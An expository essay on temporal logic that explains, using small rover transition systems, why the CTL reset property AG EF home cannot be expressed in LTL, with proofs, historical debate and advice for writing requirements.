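# Why the reset property AG EF cannot be expressed in linear temporal logic

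## The reset property and the two kinds of temporal logic

The reset property requires that a machine or program always be able to return to a safe starting state, whatever has happened so far. A device with a reset button should have this property, and so should a robot that must not drive anywhere it cannot leave. Branching-time temporal logic expresses the requirement with the short formula AG EF home. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the other standard language for such requirements, has no equivalent formula. Every LTL formula is true of some system that lacks the reset property or false of some system that has it.

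Temporal logic extends propositional logic with operators for time, such as "always" and "eventually". Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in the late 1970s, and two versions soon competed. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*, trace the difference to two views of time. If time is linear, each moment has one possible future, and a formula describes a single course of events. If time branches, a moment may have several possible futures, and a formula can specify whether something happens in all of them or only in some.

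Lamport (1980), in *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'*, gave the same formulas a linear and a branching reading and compared the two. In the linear reading, "not never" and "sometime" mean the same thing. As Lamport's later note on the paper puts it, if it does not always rain, then it eventually stops raining. In the branching reading, "not never home" is weaker than "sometime home" because it requires only that some future leads home. Lamport proved that no linear-time formula matches this weaker statement. Lamport counted a formula as holding of a system only if it was true in every state, so the theorem comes very close to the result about the reset property. Emerson and Halpern later proved the theorem again for models in which the possible futures depend only on the current state, as in the systems defined next.

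### Transition systems, paths and traces

A *transition system* models a machine as a set of states, the possible steps between them, an initial state, and labels. A *label* is a basic fact, such as "home", that is true or false in each state. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) gives a fuller definition that allows several initial states and attaches an action to each step, but the reset property needs neither.

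As an example, system R1 models a rover with a charging dock. It has two states, Dock and Field, and starts at Dock. From either state, the rover can stay or drive to the other. The only label, "home", is true at Dock and false at Field.

A *path* from a state is an infinite sequence of states that begins there, with a possible step from each state to the next. A *run* of the system is a path from its initial state. A state is *reachable* if some finite number of steps, possibly zero, leads to it from the initial state. In R1 both states are reachable.

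The *trace* of a run is what remains when only the labels stay visible. For each state along the run, the trace records the set of labels true there. Suppose that the rover drives out at once, spends two steps in the field, and then returns to the dock for good. The run is Dock, Field, Field, Dock, Dock, and so on, and its trace is

{home}, ∅, ∅, {home}, {home}, …

Two different states with the same labels produce the same entry in a trace. A trace also omits the steps that the rover could have taken but did not.

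Paths are infinite only if every state has at least one successor, which is a standard assumption in the theory. Real models sometimes contain dead ends. Baier and Katoen suggest either repairing the model or adding a new "stop" state after each dead end, with a step from the stop state to itself. Emerson and Halpern instead repeat the last state forever. The choice hardly matters for most purposes, but it can change whether the reset property holds. If a program halts in its home state and the modeller adds a stop state without the label "home", the program can reach a state from which it never gets home. Repeating the last state avoids this by keeping the program in its home state.

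### Linear temporal logic: formulas about one trace

An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace. The simplest formula is a label, which is true of a trace if the trace's first entry contains it. "Not", "and", "or" and "implies" combine formulas, and four operators refer to later entries. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any LTL formulas. The definitions come from Gordon's Cambridge lectures on temporal logic.

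| Formula | Usual reading | True of a trace when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ is true of the trace that starts at the second entry |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true of the trace that starts at some entry, possibly the first |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true of the trace that starts at each entry |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true of the trace that starts at some entry, and φ is true of the trace that starts at each earlier entry |

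On the rover's trace above, "home" is true and X home is false, because the second entry is empty. F home is true and G home is false. The formula X((not home) U home) is true because, from the second entry on, the trace has two entries without "home" and then one with it. The operators also combine into more useful requirements, such as Gordon's example G(request implies F acknowledgement), which is true of a trace if an acknowledgement follows every request. One acknowledgement can serve several requests.

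A system satisfies an LTL formula if the traces of all its runs satisfy it. Baier and Katoen state this rule for any *linear-time property*, by which they mean any set of infinite traces, whether or not a formula defines it. A system satisfies the property if all its traces are in that set.

Because this rule requires all traces to satisfy a formula, a system can fail both a formula and its negation, even though each trace satisfies exactly one of the two. For example, R1 does not satisfy G home, since the rover may leave the dock. It does not satisfy "not G home" either, since the rover may stay at the dock forever.

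Randour (2021), in *Formal Methods for System Design*, describes the rule as an implicit "for all paths" in front of every LTL formula. LTL can still be used to answer some questions about what is possible. To find out whether any run of R1 visits Field, one can check G home and reverse the verdict, because some run visits Field exactly when not every run stays home. One such reversal is not enough for the reset property, which requires a way home from every point of every run. Randour explains that this takes a "some path" nested inside an "all paths".

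### Computation tree logic: formulas about possible futures

Computation tree logic (CTL) makes the two kinds of path quantifier explicit. It is named after the infinite tree that results from drawing the initial state, all its possible next states, all of their possible next states, and so on. The branches of this tree are the runs of the system.

In *Computation Tree Logic*, Clouston (2025) uses the operator X to motivate the notation. When a state has several successors, "next φ" could mean that φ holds in all the next states or in at least one of them. CTL resolves this ambiguity by putting a *path quantifier* in front of the operator. A means "on all paths from this state" and E means "on some path from this state". AX φ and EX φ are therefore different formulas, and F, G and U each have an A form and an E form too. Every temporal operator must have its own quantifier directly in front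 of it, so neither G home nor AGF home is a CTL formula.

A CTL formula is true or false of a state, while an LTL formula is true or false of a trace. A system satisfies a CTL formula if its initial state does.

The formula AG EF home is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost part, home, is true at the states that carry the label. EF home is true at a state if some path from it contains a state where home is true. The starting state counts, so EF home is always true at a home state itself. Since every state has a successor, any finite route can continue into an infinite path, and EF home therefore means simply that a finite number of steps can lead home. Finally, AG EF home is true at a state if EF home is true everywhere on all paths from it. At the initial state this amounts to the following condition:

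for every reachable state s, there is a state t such that t is reachable from s and home is true at t.

Lecturers and textbooks use this formula as a standard example, under several names. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, writes AG EF init to require that the system can return to its initial state from any reachable state. Gordon writes AG(EF Restart) and notes that LTL cannot express it. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, follows Baier and Katoen's textbook in writing ∀□∃♦ start, where the square means "always" and the diamond "eventually".

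The negation of AG EF home is EF AG not home, because "not on all paths always φ" is the same as "on some path eventually not φ", and "on no path eventually home" is the same as "on all paths always not home". A system therefore lacks the reset property exactly when it can reach a state from which every path avoids home forever. That state and everything reachable from it form a *trap*, a set of states that contains no home state and that no path leaves.

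### Where the term "home state" comes from

The term comes from the theory of Petri nets, a graphical model of parallel processes. A Petri net has places that hold tokens, and transitions that remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others when they fire. A distribution of tokens over the places, called a *marking*, serves as a state. Murata (1989), in *Petri Nets*, calls a net *reversible* if the initial marking is reachable from every reachable marking. Many applications only need to return to some safe state, not necessarily the initial one, so Murata relaxes the condition and calls a marking a *home state* if it is reachable from every reachable marking. Desel and Esparza (1995), in *Free Choice Petri Nets*, call this a home marking.

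Liveness in Petri net theory also follows the pattern "always still possible". In Murata's definition, a net is *live* if, from every marking it can reach, it can eventually fire any given transition. This is the reset property with "transition t can fire" in place of "home", required for every transition t. Being live and being reversible do not imply each other.

*Existence of home states in Petri nets is decidable* (Best and Esparza, 2016) gives everyday examples of home states. Some electronic devices enter a home state automatically after a period of inactivity, and others when the user presses a "reset" button. Self-stabilising systems, which recover from failures without outside help, should preferably end up in one.

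Best and Esparza also define a *home space*, a set of markings such that every reachable marking can reach at least one member of the set. A home space need not contain a home state in Murata's sense. For example, suppose a rover can drive to either of two docks but can never leave the one it enters. The two docks together are a home space because every reachable state can reach a dock, but neither is a home state because it can't be reached from the other.

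*On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and Its Ackermannian Complexity* (Jančar and Leroux, 2024) extends the definition to all transition systems. A set H is a home space for a set X of starting states if every state reachable from X can reach H. If X contains only the initial state and H contains all states labelled "home", this is exactly the condition AG EF home. The rover with two docks satisfies it. In temporal logic it is convenient to call any state labelled "home" a home state. The reset property then requires that some home state always remain reachable.

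Transition systems record which steps are possible but not how likely they are. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds probabilities and an agent. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. For example, the action "drive home" might take a rover from Field to Dock with probability 0.9 and leave it in Field with probability 0.1. A *policy* is a rule that picks the agent's action based on either the current state alone or the whole history so far. Removing the probabilities from an MDP, while keeping every step that some action can produce with positive probability, gives an ordinary transition system.

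### Three rover systems

Either of two small changes to R1 makes the reset property fail. System R2 keeps all of R1's steps and adds a third state, Ditch, which the rover can enter from Field but cannot leave. System R3 has the same two states as R1 but lacks the step from Field back to Dock. In all three systems the rover starts at Dock, and "home" is true only at Dock.

| System | Steps | States where EF home is true | States where EF home is false | AG EF home at Dock |
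|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Dock→Dock, Dock→Field, Field→Field, Field→Dock | Dock, Field | none | true |
| R2 | the steps of R1, Field→Ditch, Ditch→Ditch | Dock, Field | Ditch | false |
| R3 | Dock→Dock, Dock→Field, Field→Field | Dock | Field | false |

The reachable states in R1 are Dock and Field. EF home is true at Dock because Dock is a home state, and it is true at Field because R1 can move from Field to Dock in one step. R1 therefore has the reset property, even though one of its runs goes to Field and stays there forever, because the step back to Dock is always available from Field.

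By the same reasoning, EF home is true at Dock and Field in R2. But Ditch is reachable through Field, and the only path from Ditch stays there forever. EF home is therefore false at Ditch, so AG EF home is false at Dock and R2 lacks the reset property. This trap matters only because the rover can reach it. If R2 lost the step from Field to Ditch, Ditch would still be a state but would be unreachable, and R2 would have the reset property.

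In R3 the trap is Field, which the rover can reach in one step but cannot leave. EF home is still true at Dock, the initial state, so checking it only there would miss the fault. The G in AG EF home extends the check to Field, where EF home fails.

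## Proving that no LTL formula expresses the reset property

The three rover systems are enough to prove that LTL cannot express the reset property. The proof needs a standard for comparing formulas of two different logics. In a 2019 lecture on model checking, Katoen calls a CTL formula and an LTL formula equivalent if every transition system satisfies both of them or neither. The theorem is then:

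No LTL formula holds in exactly the transition systems that satisfy AG EF home.

One system on which φ and AG EF home differ in truth value is enough to rule out a single candidate φ. There are infinitely many candidates, so a proof has to rule them all out together. Two short proofs do this by comparing R1 with another rover system. The first uses R3, which has fewer runs than R1, and the second uses R2, which has the same traces as R1. Each proof shows that every LTL formula differs in truth value from AG EF home on at least one of the two systems compared.

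### Removing behaviour

R3 is R1 without the step from Field to Dock, so every run of R3 is a run of R1, and every trace of R3 is a trace of R1. Suppose some LTL formula φ is equivalent to AG EF home.

1. R1 has the reset property, so R1 satisfies φ.
2. This means that every trace of R1 satisfies φ.
3. The traces of R3 are all traces of R1, so they satisfy φ too. R3 therefore satisfies φ.
4. Since φ is equivalent to AG EF home, R3 has the reset property.

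But R3 lacks the reset property, because the rover can never leave Field. So no such φ exists.

The third step relies on the fact that if a system satisfies an LTL formula, it still does after losing some of its transitions, provided that every state keeps at least one successor. For example, if a rover can never collide with anything, taking away some of its options cannot make it collide. The reset property is different because it requires the system to have certain options, so removing one of them can make the property false.

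Gordon gives the same proof with a smaller pair of systems and credits it to Huth and Ryan's textbook *Logic in Computer Science*. The larger of the two starts in a state where P is false. It can stay there forever, or move after any number of steps to a state where P is true and remain there. The smaller system has only the starting state, with a step back to itself. The larger system can always reach P and the smaller one never can, yet every path of the smaller system is also a path of the larger one.

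The proof works however detailed the labels are. Suppose that Dock also has the label "dock" and Field the label "field", so that a trace shows exactly where the rover is at each moment. The trace still doesn't show where else the rover could have gone. The runs of R3 are still among the runs of R1, and the four steps of the proof need no changes.

There is still a possible way out. An LTL formula can tell R1 and R3 apart, because R1 has traces that R3 lacks. For example, the formula

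G((not home) implies G(not home))

means that a rover that has left home never comes back. It is true of R3 and false of R1, so checking it and reversing the verdict gives the right answer for both systems. For the simpler formula EF home, reversing the verdict on G(not home) works for every system. Perhaps some combination of checks, a few of them reversed, could express the reset property as well. To rule this out, one needs two systems that no LTL formula can tell apart.

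### Equal traces

R1 and R2 are such a pair. Both have as their traces all infinite sequences of {home} and ∅ that begin with {home}.

Every trace of either system has this form, because the rover starts at Dock and "home" is the only label. R1 can also produce any sequence of this form if the rover is at Dock whenever the entry is {home} and at Field whenever it is ∅. This is always possible, because Dock and Field each have a step to themselves and a step to the other. R2 has all the steps of R1, so it can produce the same sequence.

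The extra state in R2 therefore adds runs but no traces. If the rover drives through Field into Ditch, it can no longer come home, and the trace is {home}, ∅, ∅, ∅, and so on. R1 produces the same trace if the rover drives to Field and stays there, even though it could still come home.

Since R1 and R2 have the same traces, they satisfy the same LTL formulas. But R1 has the reset property and R2 lacks it, so no LTL formula can express the property, because such a formula would have to hold for R1 and fail for R2.

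This argument uses only the fact that a system's traces determine whether it satisfies an LTL formula. The same is true of any linear-time property, so no linear-time property is equivalent to the reset property, whether or not a formula can define it. Combining checks does not help either. If R1 and R2 get the same result on every formula, they also get the same result on "satisfies φ but not ψ" and on every other Boolean combination. For instance, the reversed check that separated R1 from R3 wrongly accepts R2. Reward machines, which assign rewards according to the labels along a run, have the same limitation.

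*Emergency kit for CTL* (Laroussinie, 2025) uses a different pair of systems with equal traces. The first system can wait in a state without the label p, or move to a state with p and stay there. The second has an additional state without p, which it can enter but never leave. In both systems, a trace either never contains p or contains it forever from some later point. AG EF p is true of the first system and false of the second. Here p marks a goal that the system keeps once it reaches it, so the result does not depend on systems that repeatedly leave home and return.

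Unlike the proof with R3, the equal-traces proof works only if some states share the same set of labels. If Ditch carried the label "ditch", the formula G(not ditch) would be true of R1 and false of R2. More generally, if no two states of a system carry the same set of labels, its traces show every step between reachable states, because each such step appears somewhere as two neighbouring entries. The set of traces therefore determines whether the system has the reset property. If the list of possible labels is also finite and known in advance, only finitely many diagrams of reachable states and steps can occur, and a very long Boolean combination of LTL verdicts can identify those with the reset property.

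Even with such labels, R1 and R3 show that a single LTL formula is not enough. Reversing the verdict on a single formula is not enough either, because R2 has all the traces of R1 and some more. If R1 fails a formula, one of its traces violates that formula. R2 has the same trace, so it fails the formula too, and both systems would pass if the verdict were reversed.

### Automata, past operators and TLA

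Adding operators to LTL cannot make the reset property expressible, as long as each formula is still true or false of a single path and a system has to satisfy it on all paths. This is because Graf (1984), in *On Lamport's comparison between linear and branching time temporal logic*, proved a result of the same kind by removing behaviour, and observed that the proof does not depend on which operators the linear-time logic has.

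An *ω-automaton*, for example, is a finite automaton that accepts or rejects infinite sequences. Such automata can define some properties that LTL cannot, such as "home is true at every second entry, whatever happens in between". But an automaton still accepts or rejects each trace on its own, so the traces it accepts form a linear-time property, and R1 and R2 show that no linear-time property expresses the reset property.

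Some versions of LTL add operators for the past, such as "once" and "since", which let a formula refer from a later entry back to earlier ones. This is convenient for a requirement such as "the rover drives out only if it has charged". However, a formula is still true or false of a trace, and no part of the trace, past or future, shows the other steps that the rover could have taken.

TLA, the Temporal Logic of Actions, is Lamport's logic for specifying concurrent systems. Its formulas are true or false of a *behaviour*, an infinite sequence of states in which each state assigns values to variables. A TLA formula can refer to these variables, so it could distinguish Field from Ditch unless the specification hid the rover's position. The equal-traces proof is therefore not the natural one here, but the proof with R3 carries over directly. In TLA a system is a formula, true of exactly the behaviours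 that the system allows. A system satisfies a requirement if its formula implies the requirement. R3 allows only behaviours that R1 also allows, so the formula for R3 implies the formula for R1. R3 therefore satisfies every requirement that R1 satisfies. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport (1998) states the general result that no formula of linear-time temporal logic means "always possibly P".

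### Lamport's theorem and its repair

The earliest of these proofs is Theorem 1 of *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’*. A model in Lamport's paper consists of a set of states and a set of sequences of states, which represent the possible executions. The executions need not come from a relation that defines the possible steps. Lamport requires only that removing the first state of an execution leaves another execution, a condition now known as *suffix closure*.

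Under the branching interpretation, "not never P" is EF P in CTL, and Lamport requires it to hold at every state. EF P is true at every state if and only if AG EF P is. Lamport's theorem is therefore about a version of the reset property that covers every state, not just the reachable ones. The two versions are equivalent if every state is reachable from the initial state.

For the proof, let p be a state where P is true and q a state where P is false. Lamport defines two sets of executions over the same states:

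- Σ₁ contains the execution x, p, p, p, … for every state x other than q, and the execution q, q, q, …
- Σ₂ contains all the executions in Σ₁ and also q, p, p, p, …

With Σ₂, every state has an execution that leads to p, so "not never P" holds. With Σ₁ it fails, because the only execution from q stays in q forever. But Σ₁ is a subset of Σ₂, so any linear-time formula that is true of all executions in Σ₂ is also true of all executions in Σ₁. Therefore no linear-time formula can express "not never P". This is the proof by removing behaviour, except that Lamport removes a single execution instead of a step.

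The proof works for any set of states where P is true in some and false in others. No formula can match "not never P" for every possible set of executions over those states, even if we know in advance which states exist and what is true in each.

Emerson and Halpern accepted the theorem as mathematics but objected to the models. Lamport wanted a program's future to depend only on its current state. Suffix closure alone does not guarantee this. The executions must also satisfy *fusion closure*, which means that if two executions pass through the same state, following one up to that state and the other from there on must also give an execution.

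Σ₂ violates this condition. It contains q, q, q, … and q, p, p, p, …, so it should also contain q, q, p, p, p, …, but it doesn't. In this model, a system that starts at q can move to p immediately, but if it stays at q for even one step, it can never leave. Its possible moves from q therefore depend on how long it has been there, which can't happen in a transition system.

Emerson and Halpern also describe a third condition, *limit closure*. Roughly, an infinite sequence is an execution if every finite beginning of it is also the beginning of some execution. A set of infinite executions satisfies all three conditions exactly when it is the set of all paths of some transition system.

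The repair is simple. Emerson and Halpern prove their Theorem 3 with the same pair of transition systems as Gordon, but apply it to EF P, which is true at the start of the larger system and false at the start of the smaller one. So no LTL formula is equivalent to EF P. The pair also works for the reset property, because EF P is true at both states of the larger system, which makes AG EF P true at its start.

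Graf also restricted the comparison to transition systems, using two models with the same two states, one with p and one without. In the smaller model, each state's only step is to itself. The larger model adds a step from the state without p to the state with p. With this step, the larger model has every execution that stays in the state without p for any number of steps and then moves to the state with p, including those missing from Σ₂.

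Graf kept Lamport's way of comparing formulas, which treats two formulas as equivalent if they hold throughout the same systems, at every state or on every path. Emerson and Halpern rejected it as too coarse. The formula "P is false now but will eventually be true" can be true at some states of a system but never at all of them, so Lamport's standard makes it equivalent to "false". Graf replied to this kind of objection that people use formulas to specify whole programs, so what a formula expresses about individual states is irrelevant.

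The dispute makes no difference for the reset property. Emerson and Halpern prove that, in models that satisfy fusion closure and have an execution from every state, two state formulas p and q are equivalent by Lamport's standard exactly when AG p and AG q are equivalent at every state. If an LTL formula expressed the reset property, AG EF home, at every state, it would therefore also be equivalent to EF home, or "not never home", by Lamport's standard. Graf's version of the theorem rules that out.

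### The Clarke–Draghicescu test

A result in Clarke and Draghicescu's *Expressibility results for linear-time and branching-time logics* (1989) removes the need to look for a new pair of systems each time. As Katoen presents it, deleting all the path quantifiers from a CTL formula leaves the only LTL formula that needs to be checked. If the two formulas are not equivalent, the CTL formula has no LTL equivalent.

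Deleting A and E from AG EF home leaves GF home, which is true of a trace if "home" occurs in it infinitely often. R1 has the reset property but violates GF home, because the rover can drive to Field and stay there forever. The two formulas are therefore not equivalent, so by the test no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF home.

To see why the test works, suppose that a CTL formula Φ has some LTL equivalent ψ, and let φ be the result of deleting the path quantifiers from Φ. Take any trace and build a system with one state for each entry and a single step from each state to the next. The system has only one run, so "on all paths" and "on some path" mean the same thing in it, and deleting the quantifiers from Φ makes no difference. The trace therefore satisfies φ exactly when the system satisfies Φ, and since Φ and ψ are equivalent, exactly when the trace satisfies ψ. So φ and ψ are true of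 the same traces, and φ is also equivalent to Φ. These systems can have infinitely many states, but finite systems are enough, because two LTL formulas that agree on all traces that eventually repeat agree on every trace.

For the reset property, the test uses systems with a single run. If such a system can always get home, it always eventually does, so on these systems the reset property is equivalent to GF home. An LTL formula for the reset property would therefore agree with GF home on all of them, and hence on every trace. However, R1 has the reset property but does not satisfy GF home, so no such formula exists.

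Many CTL formulas pass the test. For example, AG(request implies AF acknowledgement) is equivalent to the LTL formula G(request implies F acknowledgement). *Automaton-Based Criteria for Membership in CTL* (Boker and Shaulian, 2018) cites a claim by Eisner and Fisman that the vast majority of properties used in practice can be expressed in both CTL and LTL. AG EF home is an exception.

A formula can also fail the test without containing any E. AF AG home requires every run to reach a state from which the rover can never leave home again. Deleting the quantifiers leaves FG home, which requires only that every run eventually stay home forever. Suppose a rover can stay at Dock or drive once through Field to a garage, where it remains. The proposition "home" is true only at Dock and the garage, so every run satisfies FG home. However, a rover that stays at Dock forever could drive out at any moment,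 so it never reaches a state where AG home is true. The system therefore violates AF AG home, which means that this formula has no LTL equivalent either.

CTL cannot express everything that LTL can. FG p has no CTL equivalent, as Lamport proved in Theorem 2 of the 1980 paper and Emerson and Halpern proved again for transition systems. Laroussinie explains that this direction is harder to prove because whenever one system satisfies an LTL formula and another doesn't, some CTL formula also separates the two. A single pair of systems therefore can't show that an LTL formula has no CTL equivalent. Emerson and Halpern instead build an infinite series of pairs in which telling the systems apart requires longer and longer CTL formulas. They also define the logic CTL*, in which A or E can stand in front of any combination of temporal operators. CTL* includes both CTL and LTL, so it can express both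 AG EF home and A(FG p). There is still no known procedure for deciding whether a given LTL formula has a CTL equivalent. Benerecetti, Della Monica and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding the Common Fragment of CTL with past and LTL*, solved the problem for CTL extended with past operators. The remaining problem is to decide when a formula can do without those operators.

### One formula for all systems

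The theorem is that no single LTL formula expresses the reset property for every system. For one fixed system the question is trivial. As Lamport noted in *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’*, every formula is either true or false of a particular model, so it is equivalent on that model to "true" or "false". The formula "true" agrees with AG EF home on R1, and "false" agrees with it on R2 and R3. This doesn't help in checking a system, because choosing the right formula requires already knowing whether the system has the reset property.

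The two proofs also show that no LTL formula expresses the reset property for any class of systems that contains both R1 and R2, or both R1 and R3. For example, if an engineer has chosen the states Dock and Field and their labels but not which steps to allow, the possible designs include R1 and R3, so no LTL formula holds in exactly the designs that have the reset property. If every state in every system of a class has exactly one successor, however, GF home does express the reset property, because each system then has only one run.

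Lamport showed in 1998 that, for any particular system, one can use its specification to build a formula that is valid exactly when P is always possible. Unlike choosing "true" or "false", building this formula does not require knowing beforehand whether the property holds. The formula is different for each system, so this does not contradict the theorem.

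## Telling the ability to return from actual return

Requirements usually start out in English, such as "the rover must always be able to return to its dock", and somebody then has to choose a formula. Most of the formulas that look right are about whether the rover does return rather than whether it can. Each of the five formulas compared below with AG EF home gives the wrong verdict on at least one of the three rover systems.

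### Formulas that resemble the reset property

The formula G(request implies F home) uses a new label, "request". For that row of the table, each system has an extra state, Recall, which the rover enters from Field when an operator calls it back. The label is true only at Recall. In R1 and R2, the only step from Recall leads to Dock. R3 has no way home from Field, so its only step from Recall leads back there. The extra state doesn't change which systems have the reset property.

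| Formula | What it requires | R1 | R2 | R3 | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG EF home | wherever the rover gets to, some route home remains | true | false | false | none |
| F home | every run is at home at least once | true | true | true | passes systems with a trap |
| EF home | a route home exists at the start | true | true | true | passes systems with a trap |
| GF home | every run is at home again and again, forever | false | false | false | rejects R1, forces trips home |
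| AG AF home | the same as GF home | false | false | false | rejects R1, forces trips home |
| G(request implies F home) | the rover comes home after every call | true | true | false | passes a trap where no call arrives |

F home is true of all three systems because the rover starts at Dock, so every run satisfies the formula at its first entry, even if the rover later drives into the ditch. F home can also be false when the rover can always return. If the rover in R1 started at Field, for example, it could stay there forever.

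EF home does express possibility, but only from the initial state. A writer may understand that the requirement is about what the rover can do and still leave out the AG.

GF home is too strong. Any system that satisfies it has the reset property, because a run that entered a trap would stop visiting home. An engineer might therefore adopt it as a cautious substitute, but it rules out R1. To satisfy GF home, R1 would have to lose the step from Field to itself, and the rover could then never spend two steps in a row in the field. More generally, if a finite system satisfies GF home, no reachable cycle avoids home, so the rover can never spend more consecutive steps away than there are states without the label "home". For a rover on a long survey, that may defeat the purpose of the trip. When steps have probabilities and the agent earns rewards, these forced returns also lower the reward it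 can earn.

A requirement can be written in CTL without being branching. AG AF home differs from the reset property AG EF home by only one letter, with A in place of E, yet it requires exactly what the LTL formula GF home does.

The ability to return does lead to actual return under *strong fairness of transitions*, an assumption that excludes any run that passes through a state infinitely often but takes one of that state's steps only finitely often. In R1, it excludes the runs that stay in Field forever, since they never take the step to Dock, which is always available. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) proves that, in a finite system under this assumption, a run reaches a goal exactly when the goal stays reachable for as long as the run has not reached it. The assumption is useful in proofs, and Lamport's method for proving possibility with a linear-time tool relies on fairness.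 But the assumption may be false for a rover, because an operator can deliberately keep the rover in the field for the whole mission.

G(request implies F home) is the most sensible of the substitutes, because it requires the rover to return home only after a call. R1 now passes. So does R2, because no call reaches a rover in the ditch. A system in which the operator can never call would pass for the same reason. The formula does guarantee the reset property if a call always remains possible, because the system can then get to a call from any reachable state and must return home afterward. But that condition is AG EF request, which is the reset property with request in place of home.

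### A question for requirement writers

We can separate most of these cases by asking whether a run that never goes home would be acceptable if the rover could have gone home at every moment.

If the answer is no, the requirement is about actual return, and LTL is enough. The right formula may be GF home or the version with a request. If the answer is yes, the writer should consider the same run with the rover stuck in the ditch. A writer who accepts the run in the first case and objects to it in the second wants R1 to pass and R2 to fail. Those two systems have the same traces, so no linear-time property can distinguish them, and the requirement needs branching time.

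For example, "an administrator can always undo the update" is about ability. A server that runs the new version forever meets this requirement as long as the old version stays available. "The lift always returns to the ground floor" is probably about actual return, since a lift that stays on the ninth floor all night has not done so. Words such as "can", "able" and "recoverable" suggest a requirement about ability, but an example of Lamport's shows that they are unreliable.

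### Whether possibility is worth specifying

In a note on the 1998 paper about proving possibility, Lamport says that one never wants to assert a possibility property as a correctness property of a system. In his view, what matters is that the system never produces a wrong answer and eventually produces some answer, and it is not interesting that it might produce the right one. For a cash machine, he takes the real condition to be that a user who presses the right buttons must receive the money, even if people say only that it should be possible to withdraw money. Possibility alone is too easy to satisfy, because even someone without an account could withdraw money if a meteorite hit the machine.

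Suppose that R2 gains a step from Ditch to Field that occurs only if a storm, an outside event like the meteorite, pushes the rover out. R2 now satisfies AG EF home, although neither the rover nor its operator can cause the rescue. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, puts the objection in terms of probability, arguing that knowing something might be true of a system is of almost no practical use without knowing how probable it is.

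Lamport also suggests that people write such properties because some formalisms cannot express that a system must do something, only that it might. This is a fair point about process algebras, which Lamport names, but it does not explain the use of AG EF home in CTL, where a writer who wants actual return can require it with AF.

Lamport was surprised to learn that Bob Kurshan regularly checked possibility properties with a model checker, a program that tests a model of a system against a formula, and then found a use for them. Checking such a property may reveal nothing interesting about the system, but it can expose a fault in the model. A model of a cash machine has to include the user, and if the user in the model can never press a button, the model is wrong. The 2025 book calls this checking a model's *accuracy*. It distinguishes two senses in which users can "always" enter input. In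 the first, they can do so immediately in every reachable state. In the second, some sequence of steps leads from every reachable state to one where they can, which has the form of the reset property. In practice Lamport recommends an easier check, that the event is possible at least once, because most people, Lamport included, spend too little time on accuracy. For example, if a model checker reports that two processes are never in their critical sections together, one should make sure that a process can enter its critical section at all.

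In 1986, Emerson and Halpern defended branching time against Lamport's original case for linear time. They still considered linear time generally adequate for verifying existing concurrent programs, because one usually wants properties that hold on all runs. Their counterexample is a process that serves a terminal and shares a resource with other processes. At any moment it may or may not receive a character. It should be possible for the process to wait forever, since a character might never be typed, while the others carry on working. It should also be possible for a character to arrive, after which the process tries to enter its critical section and handles the character there.

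The natural linear-time requirement is that the process either waits forever or eventually tries to enter. A degenerate program satisfies this by always trying to enter, whether or not anyone types. To exclude it, Emerson and Halpern add two conditions, EG waiting and EF trying, which require that there be a run where the process waits forever and a run where it eventually tries to enter.

Lamport could treat this example as a question of the model's accuracy, since the person at the keyboard is the one free to choose. That answer is weaker for program synthesis, the application that Emerson and Halpern stress, in which a tool constructs a program from its specification. The tool produces the model, so there is no finished system to compare it with. Removing behaviour never makes a true LTL formula false, so a tool that has to satisfy only LTL formulas can drop the step from Field to Dock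 and deliver R3. As Emerson and Halpern note, people have synthesised interesting programs from linear-time specifications, but they then need some means outside the logic to ensure that alternative runs exist.

In *Proving What's Possible* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Computer Things, the formal methods consultant Hillel Wayne agrees that "something good can happen" is generally less useful in a specification than "something bad can't happen" or "something good will happen". The main use of such a property is again to check the specification. A model checker may confirm that a worker in the state "Retry" always leaves it eventually, but this result is worthless if no worker can ever enter "Retry". Wayne's favourite example, however, is a fault in a product, where a user cannot shut down a computer because the system preferences program keeps interrupting the shutdown.

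Wayne's main tools, Alloy and TLA+, do not directly support possibility properties. A user can still test simple reachability by checking its negation and inverting the result, but this does not work for "always possible" requirements, which Wayne considers significantly less common. Wayne also suspects a chicken-and-egg problem, in which people who cannot check possibility properties do not get used to noticing them, and the newsletter ends by asking readers for systems where they matter. The apparent rarity of these properties is therefore weak evidence that engineers don't need them.

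For a safety requirement such as recoverability, Lamport's objection is much stronger against a pass than against a failure. A pass guarantees a route home, but that route may depend on a storm, whereas a failure means that the rover can enter a trap. The rover might never drive into the ditch, but engineers already count possible faults as defects. A rover that might collide with a person violates "never collide", whatever the probability of a collision. A trap that the rover might enter should also count as a defect.

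Lamport's rewriting of the cash machine requirement is also incomplete when applied to the rover. It gives G(request implies F home), which R2 satisfies despite the ditch. To exclude the ditch, the specification must add that a call can always get through, which for a real rover depends on radio coverage as well as on the model. A sensible specification of recoverability might require both that calls bring the rover home and that the rover can never get beyond the reach of a call.

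### How people translate such requirements

Researchers have measured how often people choose the wrong temporal formula, though only in LTL. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues ran four rounds of surveys for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022). They used the first, with 90 students in a logic course, to find questions that caused trouble. They then gave the best of these to 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had seen LTL before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. When translating English into LTL, the students got 47% of the answers wrong in both of their rounds, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Error rates for reading formulas were lower, at 23% and 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers.

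The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G, either at the front or around some part of the formula. The same mistake in CTL would turn AG EF home into EF home, which passes R2 and R3, but it is unknown whether people make it. Greenman and colleagues used only sentences that LTL can express, and they warn that a study of CTL might have found different errors. Four students in the first round and three in the second wrongly claimed that a sentence was inexpressible. Because LTL could express every sentence, the study could not show whether people notice when a sentence is inexpressible.

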